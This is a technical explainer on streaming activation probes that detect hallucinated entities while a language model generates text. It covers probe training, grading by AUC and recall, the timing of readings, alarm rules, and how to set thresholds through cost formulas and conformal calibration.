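# Probe-triggered abstention, retrieval and early stopping during text generation

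## What a streaming probe reads and what a system can do when it fires

Large language models sometimes write fluent text that is factually wrong or made up, such as an account of a court case that never took place. These errors are usually called hallucinations. One line of research tries to catch them while the model is still writing by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity at each step and estimates the risk that the current words are wrong. When the estimate is high, the software around the model can stop the answer, soften or withdraw the claim, delete the passage and try again, or look the matter up.

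### Tokens, hidden states and the output distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in a large open model such as Llama-3.3-70B, and every layer computes a vector of numbers called the token's hidden state at that layer. The language-model head converts the final layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities form the output distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Ordinary generation never revises earlier tokens, so a wrong name becomes part of the input for everything that follows it.

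Researchers have long used the output distribution itself as a measure of uncertainty. The simplest quantity is token probability, the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. (Some papers give its inverse, perplexity: a token with probability 0.25 has perplexity 4.) Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is about 0.06 when one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, and about 0.69 when two tokens have 0.5 each. High entropy means that several continuations were plausible, which doesn't necessarily mean that an error is likely. For example, a model split evenly between "car" and "automobile" has high entropy, but the choice doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

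### The probe and its cost

A probe skips the output distribution and reads a hidden state directly. In its linear form it is one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. The output p is the probe score, and a higher score means a hallucination is more likely. A streaming probe computes this score for every token as the model generates it.

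A linear probe needs very little computation. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 4,096 inputs and 4,097 parameters, according to *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), and it reads a hidden state that the model already computes to generate text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than a second language model monitoring the text. Those probes were meant to detect conversations in which bad advice could do serious harm, not hallucinations, but the computation is the same for either task.

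Measured delays are small too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) timed the copying of one layer's hidden states out of a 7-billion-parameter model. The delay was too small to resolve with one text in progress and 0.067% with eight at once, not counting the time to compute the probe's own sum. Heavier designs add more delay. *DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attached a small neural network to every layer and averaged the results, which added about 5% to generation time.

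### Grading a probe

The most common measure of a probe is AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a probe scores three wrong dates 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right ones 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong date scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong date and a right one, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

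A working system has to use a single threshold, but AUC averages over all of them, so probes are also graded on recall at a fixed false positive rate. Take a text with 1,000 correct names and 200 wrong ones, and set the threshold so that the probe flags 10% of the correct names. If it also catches 130 of the wrong ones, its recall at 10% false positives is 65%, and the system raises 100 false alarms, nearly as many as the true ones. A probe with a high AUC can still do poorly on this measure. McKenzie and colleagues' favoured probe averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data, yet on the test data their best probe found only 43% of the dangerous conversations at 1% false positives.

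False alarms matter more once an alarm changes the text. In experiments on image captions, *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) found that AUC alone did not determine how much a trigger helped. False alarms close to the threshold caused much of the harm because each one deleted a correct phrase.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A probe is calibrated if its scores match error frequencies, so that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 are errors. Halving a calibrated probe's scores leaves its AUC unchanged, because the order is the same, but the scores no longer match the error rates. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, reports a detector that scored most outputs between 0.05 and 0.20, a range in which 39% to 69% of outputs were hallucinations. Reading its score of 0.1 as a 10% risk would badly understate the risk, yet its AUC of 0.638, though modest, was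 the second best of the six methods compared.

### How Obeso and colleagues built their probe

Labeling the training data takes the most work in building a probe. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) needed to know whether each token in thousands of long answers belonged to something false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, they restricted the problem to entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations). An entity has clear first and last tokens, so a label can apply to an exact run of tokens, or span. A whole claim often lacks such boundaries, and a system may have to wait for the end of the sentence to judge it.

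Obeso and colleagues first collected prompts that draw out many checkable details, such as requests for biographies, accounts of landmark court cases and research questions that call for references. They had open models answer these prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, searched for evidence and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. They also discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word, because the annotating model sometimes flagged text that was not in the answer. Labeling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training data.

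One human annotator independently checked 50 spans and agreed with the model's labels on 84% of them. In a larger audit, the team had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual mistakes, then ran the labelling procedure on the result. The procedure caught 729 of the mistakes (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. It missed the other mistakes because the annotating model never picked them out for checking; the model correctly labelled every mistake it did pick out. The probe is therefore trained on data in which about one true entity in six has the wrong label. The same procedure labelled the long-form test answers, so some of the probe's apparent false alarms and misses are probably errors in the labels. Obeso and colleagues add that Wikipedia facts are easier to verify than most of what a model makes up, so the audit may overstate the procedure's accuracy.

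Some errors also can't be traced to a single entity. A sentence can falsely link a real person to a real institution, even though both names are correct. In such cases, the annotating model tended to mark the whole phrase. These cases were a minority; half of all spans were five tokens or fewer.

Each training label covers a whole span, even if only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits. A loss that rewarded high scores on "born" and "in" would teach the probe to flag correct tokens. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a span-max term, which uses only the highest score in the span, so it requires at least one high-scoring token in a false span and low scores on every token in a true one. Early in training, most of the weight is on ordinary token-by-token scoring, which gives a steadier signal, and it gradually shifts to the span-max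 term.

They trained two versions. The linear probe reads a layer about 95% of the way up the stack and leaves the model alone. The second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights inside the layers below the probe, which reshape the hidden states so that errors stand out better. The adapters improve detection. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, recall at 10% false positives rose from 65% to 72%, and both versions ranked errors better than entropy did. But the language-model head sits downstream of the same hidden states, so the adapters can alter what the model writes. To limit this, the team added a penalty for any drift of the output distribution away from the original. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the penalty matters:

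| Version | AUC on long answers | Win rate against the original model | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 50.0% (text unchanged) | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, strong penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The penalty removes the damage to the model while keeping nearly all of the gain in detection. Without it, comparisons of text before and after an intervention are hard to interpret, because the adapters have already changed the text. Obeso and colleagues saw signs of this in a few examples, where a lightly penalised model cited a study and then added that it could not verify the reference.

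### What the score tracks

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling a stored association, not whether its output is true. If so, it is misleading to call the probe a lie detector or a truth detector. A model completing a sentence about the birthplace of an obscure Brenda Johnston may produce "Portland" without recalling any association. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which is false but draws on a strong association between the two names.

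To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how far the output distribution moved. A large shift meant the answer depended on an association with the name. Detectors reliably found errors that lacked such an association, with AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 on a Llama model. For errors based on a strong false association, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

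Errors of the Chicago kind made up only 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors in this data, but nearly 30% of its errors on the most popular third or so of subjects, ranked by Wikipedia page views. A probe will therefore tend to miss confident mistakes about famous people and places, which many users ask about.

### From score to action

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a null result for correcting errors by steering, which directly edits the hidden states that revealed them. The probe supplies only a score, so the system has to act outside it. This requires a trigger, a rule that turns the score into an action, and the rule is usually a threshold. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which applies this to multi-step reasoning, the probe fires when sigmoid(w·h + b) reaches a fixed value, and the system may intervene at most three times per problem to limit overhead.

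Generation resumes after the action unless the action was to stop. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built the full loop around Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. One probe marks where an entity begins and ends, and another scores it for hallucination. If the score is above 0.7, the system prompts the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct the entity. The system can then insert the resulting text into the answer, where the model reads it as it continues. At the 0.7 threshold, 85% of the alarms were right, and the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations.

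A system can take four main actions, and each depends on a different assumption about the model's knowledge. Halting, which Obeso and colleagues tried on short factual questions, makes sense if the model lacks the fact and giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Hedging or retracting makes sense if the model can recognise a doubtful claim when a prompt points to it, or can replace the claim with a vaguer one that is true. Rolling back, which means deleting the last few tokens and sampling new ones, makes sense if the model has the fact but sampled tokens that led away from it. Retrieval makes sense if the model lacks the fact but a search can find a document that contains it.

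Guo and colleagues illustrate rollback with a question about Fullers Bridge, which is in Sydney. The model writes "New Zealand", the probe fires, and after a rollback the model writes "Australia". This works only if "Australia" was already among the likely continuations. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) is sceptical on this point, because the model that checks the text is the same one that made the mistake, and it has little means of correcting itself when it is confidently wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that once the wrong person's name is in the text, adjusting the words after it may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person, whereas deleting the name or fetching a document can change who the sentence is about.

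This fits awkwardly with the results of Cheang and colleagues. Probes are best at catching errors that come from missing knowledge, and resampling helps least with those errors.

### Which models the evidence covers

Probes need access to hidden states, which companies that sell a model through an API do not normally expose. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, none of which are among the most capable current models. Developers with access can use the same technique on commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes on a deployed commercial model that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, but they classified whole texts rather than flagging individual false names.

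As a partial workaround, people who can't access a model's hidden states can have an open "observer" model read its text and apply a probe to the observer's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes' AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they judged other models' answers. All of the probes did worse on the output of larger models than smaller ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to monitor a frontier model with a small one. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applied the idea to several generators, two of them closed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 on the two generators that hallucinated least, which did so in roughly 10% of cases. The observer also has to process all of the text a second time, so this method needs noticeably more compute than probing the generator directly.

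## When to read the score: before, during or after the doubtful words

A streaming probe can produce a score at every token, so the designer has to decide which scores can trigger an action. The system can use the score at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. It can also check each token of the answer as the model writes it, or wait until a name, date or sentence is complete and score the whole span. Acting on an early score saves computation and keeps users from seeing errors, but a later score is based on more evidence.

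### Before the answer and after it

Guo and colleagues compared probing before and after the model responds. They trained probes on the last layer of Vicuna-7B, an open model, to predict whether it answers a question correctly. Some probes read hidden states from the question alone, and others from the finished response. Reading the response gave a higher AUC on all three datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and TriviaQA (trivia).

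*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) makes a similar comparison on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its best probe learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state. The table shows this probe's average over the five models on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions (real search queries) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts).

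| Source | Dataset | AUC before the answer | AUC after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | SciQ | 0.649 | 0.872 |
| Guo and colleagues | CoQA | 0.630 | 0.769 |
| Guo and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.683 | 0.757 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | SQuAD | 0.780 | 0.823 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Natural Questions | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | HotpotQA | 0.650 | 0.715 |

The gain from waiting is much smaller in the lower half of the table, and on Natural Questions it almost disappears. For Qwen3.5-9B, reading the score before the answer worked better on that dataset (0.815 against 0.773). The largest average gain was on HotpotQA, where the model has to work through several facts to answer.

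A probe's design can matter more than when it is read. On SQuAD, a plain linear probe averaged 0.629 before the answer and 0.716 after it, both well below the 0.780 that the better probe reached before the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found a similar result with a probe that adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input. Their probe, read before the answer, beat a plain linear probe read near the end of the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. So part of the large gap in Guo and colleagues' results may come from probes that extract information from the question poorly.

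When the probe design is held fixed, later readings are usually better. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained linear probes on Hindi or English and tested them on a mixture of the two. In all six pairs of model and training language, AUC was 0.010 to 0.058 higher at the last token of the answer than at the last token of the prompt. However, the text was synthetic, and one of the three models got fewer than 1% of the mixed-language questions right, so its figures depend on about twenty correct answers. *Detection Without Correction* also reports a few exceptions, models in which the signal was strongest before the first token.

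Waiting until the end of a response to read the score can make it less reliable. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the final token's hidden state is often noisy because the model has gone off topic or started repeating itself. Reading the last token of the first sentence worked better, since models often state the answer in that sentence.

Each answer in these experiments got a single score. One score is enough to decide whether to answer a trivia question or search for documents first. It is much less useful for a biography with forty checkable details, most of them right, because a score taken before the first word can't show which detail is wrong.

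### Why a finished phrase is easier to judge

Before the model answers, some of the uncertainty is about which answer it will happen to sample. If a model gets a question right half the time, the best possible score before it answers is 0.5, whether the answer turns out right or wrong. To account for this, Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, rather than whether one particular answer was wrong.

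Within an answer, a half-written name causes a similar problem. In Guo and colleagues' example, the model places Fullers Bridge, which is in Sydney, in New Zealand. After "Fullers Bridge is in New", the next words could be "Zealand", which is wrong, or "South Wales", which is right. A probe that fires on "New" is predicting the rest of the name. One token later, the claim is complete and the probe can score what the model wrote.

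The timing also depends on which hidden state the probe reads. The state that produces "Zealand" exists before the software picks that token. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes this as a short window in which a system could act before the word joins the output. But the hidden state of "Zealand" itself exists only one step later, when the model has processed the word as input. A probe that reads each token's own state therefore scores it slightly late, even if it scores every token.

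Guo and colleagues also found that their detector placed errors, on average, slightly after they had begun. This is more direct evidence for waiting a few tokens than their AUC comparison, which tested only the question and the finished response.

### How quickly an alarm follows an error

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures for reading the score on the token. Its monitor measures how much the hidden state changes from each layer to the next and feeds those changes, along with a summary of all the layers, to a small neural network. The monitor's score crosses 0.70 within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the start of an error. Stopping at that point would save an average of 18.4 further tokens on hallucinated answers. At the token level, precision is 71.8% and recall is 68.4%, so more than a quarter of the flagged tokens are correct and almost a third of the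 wrong ones are missed.

The delay figure is hard to rely on. Badu illustrates it with a single sentence, "The capital of France is Zurich", and doesn't say how many errors the average covers or how annotators decided where each one began. Badu also reports no false alarm rate with the delay, although a monitor can always react faster if it is allowed to fire more often, and did not test how often the monitor would interrupt a correct answer. The monitor's AUC over whole answers was a modest 0.755 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper also contradicts itself on the loss on other models and datasets, which is below 3.5 percentage points in the text but reaches 4.3 in the table.

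Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured delay and false alarms together. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on source documents, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Statisticians have long studied how fast an alarm can respond to a change in a stream of data, and their theory gives a lower limit:

delay ≥ ln(γ) / D

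Here γ is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence per wrong token. With one false alarm per 100 correct tokens and Itkin's estimate of 3.5 for D, the limit is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

Itkin's detectors came nowhere near it. At that false alarm rate, a linear classifier caught 31% of the errors and took 31 tokens to react to those it caught. A stronger classifier caught 40% and took 18 tokens. The fastest detector, a recurrent network that accumulates evidence over time, took 11.5 tokens but caught only 24%. When Itkin counted each missed error as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Marked errors were about 11 tokens long on average, so many alarms would arrive after the false passage had ended.

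These detectors used features of the text and token probabilities, not hidden states. A good probe could supply more evidence per token, which would lower the limit, so Badu's 1.2 tokens is possible. But without a false alarm rate, we can't compare it with Itkin's results, which are the safer guide for designing a system.

The results in Snel and Oh (2025), *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, count against waiting. On RAGTruth, entropy detected the first wrong token with an AUC close to 0.8, but the AUC was only slightly above 0.5 for the tokens after it. This makes sense for a signal taken from the output distribution, because the model may spread its probability over several words before writing "New" but then put nearly all of it on "Zealand". The strength of the first-token signal also varied greatly between responses.

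Snel and Oh did not test hidden states, though they suspect the same pattern would be stronger there. Guo and colleagues' lagging detector suggests the opposite, that the evidence takes a few tokens to build up. A system can allow for both possibilities by keeping earlier scores. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector that carries forward evidence from the first wrong token, so its score stays high over the rest of the error.

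### Turning token scores into one decision

The simplest trigger fires as soon as any token's score passes a threshold. Obeso and colleagues used this method to halt short answers. It reacts quickly, but every token is another chance for a false alarm. If each correct token has an independent 1% chance of setting it off, a correct answer of 120 tokens has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. Itkin points out that keeping that chance near 1% requires a rate of about one in 10,000 per token.

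Single readings are also noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probes through the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The probes predicted harmful answers and mistakes in mathematics, not invented facts. Single-token readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harmfulness task, reading only the last token gave an average AUC of 0.720. Averaging the hidden representations over the text so far gave 0.913, and keeping the strongest value in each dimension gave 0.925. The running average became slower to respond as the text grew. Pooling over all the text so far is suitable for judging a whole answer, but it makes a single error, such as a wrong date, harder to locate.

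For individual facts, Obeso and colleagues give each entity the score of its highest-scoring token. Averaging would dilute a single high score. If the four tokens of a wrong date score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their mean is only 0.3. But taking the maximum produces more false alarms in long spans. If each correct token has a 2% chance of an accidental high score, a five-token name has about a 10% chance of being flagged, and a twenty-token phrase has a 33% chance.

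Scoring a span also requires knowing where it begins and ends. In Obeso and colleagues' evaluation, the annotating model had already marked the entities, so their recall figures are for a somewhat easier task than live monitoring. A live system has to find the boundaries itself, for example with a second probe like the one Prasad and colleagues trained. If that probe misses a name, the system never scores it, and if the probe ends the span at "New" in "New York", the score covers only part of the name.

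Guo and colleagues use a sliding window over the last ten tokens, and their system acts if any score in the window is above 0.5. A single high score therefore still triggers it immediately, just as it would without the window. The window lets the system delete text from before the flagged token, which allows for the detector's lag. Averaging the scores in the window would filter out isolated spikes, but it could also hide a one-token error among nine correct tokens.

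An accumulating rule offers a compromise. Itkin uses a standard one called CUSUM, which keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t))

The evidence e(t) is positive for a suspicious token and negative for an ordinary one, and the alarm sounds when the running total reaches a set level. If that level is 3, one token worth 2 points doesn't trigger the alarm, but two in a row do. The rule therefore tends to miss very short errors, such as a single wrong digit. It can also flag correct words just after an error, before the total has fallen back. In Itkin's tests, accumulation shortened the delay by about 4.5 tokens, while replacing the linear classifier with a better one shortened it by about 13. Improving the token scores is the better choice if a team can do only one of the two.

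### The price of waiting, and buffering

If the system shows each token immediately, the user may read a false name before the probe flags it. The risk is greater when the system scores whole sentences than when it scores single names.

The error also affects what the model writes next. In Guo and colleagues' illustration, the text places the bridge in New Zealand and then mentions easier travel for New Zealanders. Correcting the country's name is no longer enough, because the later statement is wrong too.

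A system can deal with the first problem by buffering, which means holding back the newest tokens until the probe has scored them and the ones that follow. This delays the display slightly but doesn't slow generation. Guo and colleagues measured about 30 milliseconds per token on an 8-billion-parameter model, so a ten-token buffer adds a delay of roughly 0.3 seconds, and buffering a 25-token sentence adds about 0.75 seconds. If the output goes to a file or another program instead of a waiting reader, the system can hold back the whole answer with little downside.

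The right buffer length depends on the length of the errors and the detector's delay. Under the statistical model that Itkin fitted to RAGTruth, about 62% of false passages end within ten tokens and about 91% within 25. A ten-token buffer would be slightly shorter than the average delay of Itkin's fastest detector and far shorter than that of the linear one. Releasing text only at the end of a name or sentence also helps, so that the reader never sees "New" while the system is still judging "Zealand".

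Buffering keeps flagged text from the reader, but the model still takes every token it generates as input. When the probe flags the held text, the system has to remove it from the model's input as well as from the display queue, or add a correction to that input. Otherwise the next sentence may repeat the error that the buffer hid.

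## Choosing the threshold: factual precision against lost information

Every trigger needs a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also acts on more correct statements. The best setting depends on how serious it is to miss an error compared with acting on a correct statement, and on how common errors are in the text.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Deletion is the simplest case. Suppose the probe is calibrated, so that a claim with score p has probability p of being false. Keeping a false claim costs L_error, and deleting a true one costs L_lost. The expected cost of keeping the claim is p × L_error, and the expected cost of deleting it is (1 − p) × L_lost. Deletion is cheaper when

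p > L_lost / (L_lost + L_error)

If an error is four times as bad as a lost truth, the system should delete any claim whose probability of being false is above 0.2, even though some of those claims are probably true. A threshold of 0.7 would be right only if losing a truth were more than twice as bad as leaving an error.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.8, a mistake loses four points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of error is below 0.2, as in the example above. Most popular benchmarks instead give zero for both a mistake and an abstention, which is equivalent to setting t to 0, so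 a guess always scores at least as well as abstaining.

Retrieval needs a different formula because a search can repair an error as well as remove it. Let g be the chance that a search repairs a false claim, h the chance that it spoils a true one, and c the cost of searching, in units where one error costs 1. A search brings an expected gain of p × g and an expected loss of (1 − p) × h + c, so it pays when

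p > (c + h) / (g + h)

With g = 0.6, h = 0.05 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 0.10/0.65, or about 0.15. A slow, expensive search with c = 0.3 raises it to 0.54. If c is larger than g, searching is never worthwhile, even for a claim that is certainly false. The formula also works for rollback, with g as the chance that resampling finds the right answer. Resampling takes little compute, but with g = 0.2, h = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the threshold is still about 0.37, because resampling repairs few errors and spoils some correct text.

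Each action therefore needs its own threshold, and adding an action can move the others. Suppose the system can either delete or search, with the penalties above and a penalty of 0.25 for losing a true claim. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is to keep claims that score below 0.15, search for those between 0.15 and 0.25, and delete those above 0.25. Deletion is better at high scores because the search leaves 40% of errors in place. If the system couldn't search, it would delete claims that score above 0.2.

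### A long answer worked through

This example uses invented but realistic numbers for an answer containing 60 claims, 20% of them false. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, counted an average of 50 claims per answer on one set of prompts and 61 on another. The probe catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones, about what Obeso and colleagues achieved with their best probes on long text. Those probes score entities, so the example assumes that each claim depends on one entity. The second column repeats the calculation for an answer in which 5% of the claims are false.

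| | 20% false | 5% false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 48 | 57 |
| False claims | 12 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| False alarms | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 64% | 27% |
| Factual precision before deletion | 80% | 95% |
| Factual precision after deletion | 92% | 98% |
| Share of true claims lost | 10% | 10% |

In the first answer, deleting every flagged claim leaves 43.2 true claims and 3.6 false ones. This raises precision by 12 points but removes a tenth of the true claims. In the second answer, the probe is just as good at telling true claims from false ones, but there are so few errors that almost three-quarters of the claims it flags are true. Deleting the flagged claims removes 5.7 true claims and 2.1 false ones.

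If an error is four times as bad as a lost truth, even the second trade is worth making on average. But a higher threshold would be better, because the flagged claims scoring just above the threshold are the least likely to be errors. Suppose the scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.90, which reproduces the 70% recall. If 5% of claims are false, the best threshold flags only about 4% of true claims and catches about half of the errors. If 20% are false, the best threshold is lower, so it flags 18% of true claims and catches 82% of the errors.

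The cost formula still gives 0.2 in both cases. What changes is the raw score that corresponds to a 20% risk. A probe calibrated on text with one error rate will be miscalibrated on text with another, and the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new error rate as odds / old error rate as odds)

where odds are p/(1 − p). *Grounding Probes* gives an idea of how much this matters. Its probes were fairly well calibrated on a test set where 34.9% of answers contained unsupported content, but GPT-4 wrote such content in only 9.3% of its answers on the same benchmark, and weaker models did so in more than half. If the probe is calibrated at 34.9% and the rate falls to 10%, a score of 0.5 means a risk of only 17%, assuming the probe separates right from wrong as well as before. To act at a true risk of 20%, the system would have to set the threshold at about 0.55.

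Stopping the whole answer at the first alarm is far harsher than deleting one claim. With a 10% false positive rate per claim and independent alarms, an answer with 48 true claims has a 0.9^48, or about 0.6%, chance of finishing without a false alarm. The first false alarm would come after about ten true claims on average. For 90% of such answers to finish without one, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.2% per claim, and the bell-curve probe would then catch only 15% of the errors. Real alarms probably cluster in certain answers, so somewhat more answers would finish without a false alarm than this calculation suggests. Halting is easier to justify when the answer holds a single claim, as with the short factual questions in SimpleQA, where Obeso and colleagues tested it.

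### Measuring what an answer loses

Measuring only factual precision rewards saying less. A biography cut down to "Amelia Earhart was American" has perfect precision. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual score for filtered answers, the share in which every remaining claim is true, even counts an empty answer as a success. The paper therefore also reports how many answers still contain any claims and what share of the true claims survives filtering.

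The simplest measure of informativeness is the number of correct claims per answer, which fell from 48 to 43.2 in the first example above. It gives equal credit to a birth date and to the statement that someone was a person. Goren and colleagues weight each claim by how far it narrows the possibilities:

I = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Because fewer people were born in London, "born in London" carries more information, about 0.39 units compared with 0.28 for "born in England". Coverage is the information left in the edited answer divided by the information in the original. In a sample of 100 cases, coverage based on Wikidata had a correlation of 0.80 with coverage based on one person's estimates, but the two differed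 by 0.11 on average. The measure is better suited to comparing systems over many answers than to judging a single answer.

Multiplying a claim's truth by its information combines the two in one score. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about London and a 90% chance of being right about England, the expected scores are 0.23 and 0.25, so the vaguer claim is better. If the chance for London rises to 75%, the specific claim is better. Like ordinary benchmarks, the score has the weakness of giving zero to both false and missing claims, so deleting a claim can't raise it unless the designer adds a penalty for errors.

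An answer can also keep most of its information but lose the part the user wanted. Chen and colleagues use a language model to check whether the filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also run this check on just the answers that passed it before filtering, which separates the filter's damage from the original model's failures.

A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off across all thresholds, with coverage on the horizontal axis and the share of remaining claims that are false on the vertical axis. If all claims carry equal information, the first example moves from 100% coverage and 20% risk to 78% coverage and 7.7% risk. Coverage falls further than the 10% loss of true claims because deleting false claims also lowers coverage. Deleting claims at random would give a flat line at 20% risk, while a perfect probe would reach zero risk at 80% coverage.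 The area under the curve summarises the result in one number, and lower is better.

Developers should compare probes on a curve like this, at the risk they intend to run, instead of choosing the one with the highest AUC. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of scoring the steps of written reasoning. They kept each text up to its first alarm and set every threshold for the same 5% risk. In some comparisons, the method with the higher AUC kept less text, which can happen because a single very high score on an early correct step cuts off everything after it.

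### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The cost formulas need calibrated probabilities, which many probes don't provide. An alternative is to choose a target, such as flagging at most 10% of true claims, and find the threshold that meets it on labelled answers. These answers should be separate from the ones used to train the probe, because a probe usually separates true claims from false ones better on its training examples than on new text.

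Conformal methods add a guarantee that holds for a limited number of labelled examples and any scoring method, however poor. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the version for factual text. It works as follows when a high score means high risk:

1. Collect 99 answers and label every claim in them as true or false.
2. For each answer, record the lowest score of any false claim. (An answer with no false claims gets a value higher than any possible score.) If the system keeps only claims that score below this value, everything it keeps from that answer is true.
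3. Sort the 99 values and take the tenth lowest as the threshold.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores at or above the threshold.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its unknown value is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest. In the other 90% of cases, every claim the system keeps is true.

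Mohri and Hashimoto used confidence ratings from GPT-4 as their scores. The share of answers with no errors rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a set of requests for biographies, and from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions. The filtered answers kept most of the original claims.

Chen and colleagues lost more information in their tests. At strict targets, every scoring method they tried kept few of the true claims, and many answers ended up empty. This happened because the guarantee applies to whole answers, so a single remaining error counts as a failure. In the worked example, if an answer contains 12 false claims and the probe detects each independently, catching all of them in 90% of answers requires a recall of about 99%. The bell-curve probe reaches that recall only by deleting about 70% of the true claims. This kind of filter also can't correct false claims. *Document Summarization with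 Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes more generally that the quality of the result depends on the scores and on how common false claims are in the original text.

A less strict option is to control the share of false claims instead. Goren and colleagues chose thresholds this way using 30% of their prompts, repeated the procedure 100 times for each model and dataset, and found that the actual share was usually close to the target. Their theory treats all claims as interchangeable, but claims in one answer share a subject and are often wrong together. The roughly 2,750 claims from about 55 biographies therefore provide less independent evidence than 2,750 claims from separate answers would.

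Two other methods suit a system that reads the score during generation. Cheung and colleagues calibrate the decision to keep text up to the first alarm. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of calibration texts with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ target risk

where n is the number of calibration texts. With 99 texts and a 5% target, at most four may fail. With fewer than 19 texts, no threshold qualifies and the system keeps nothing. Because the method counts whole texts, the steps within a text can depend on each other in any way.

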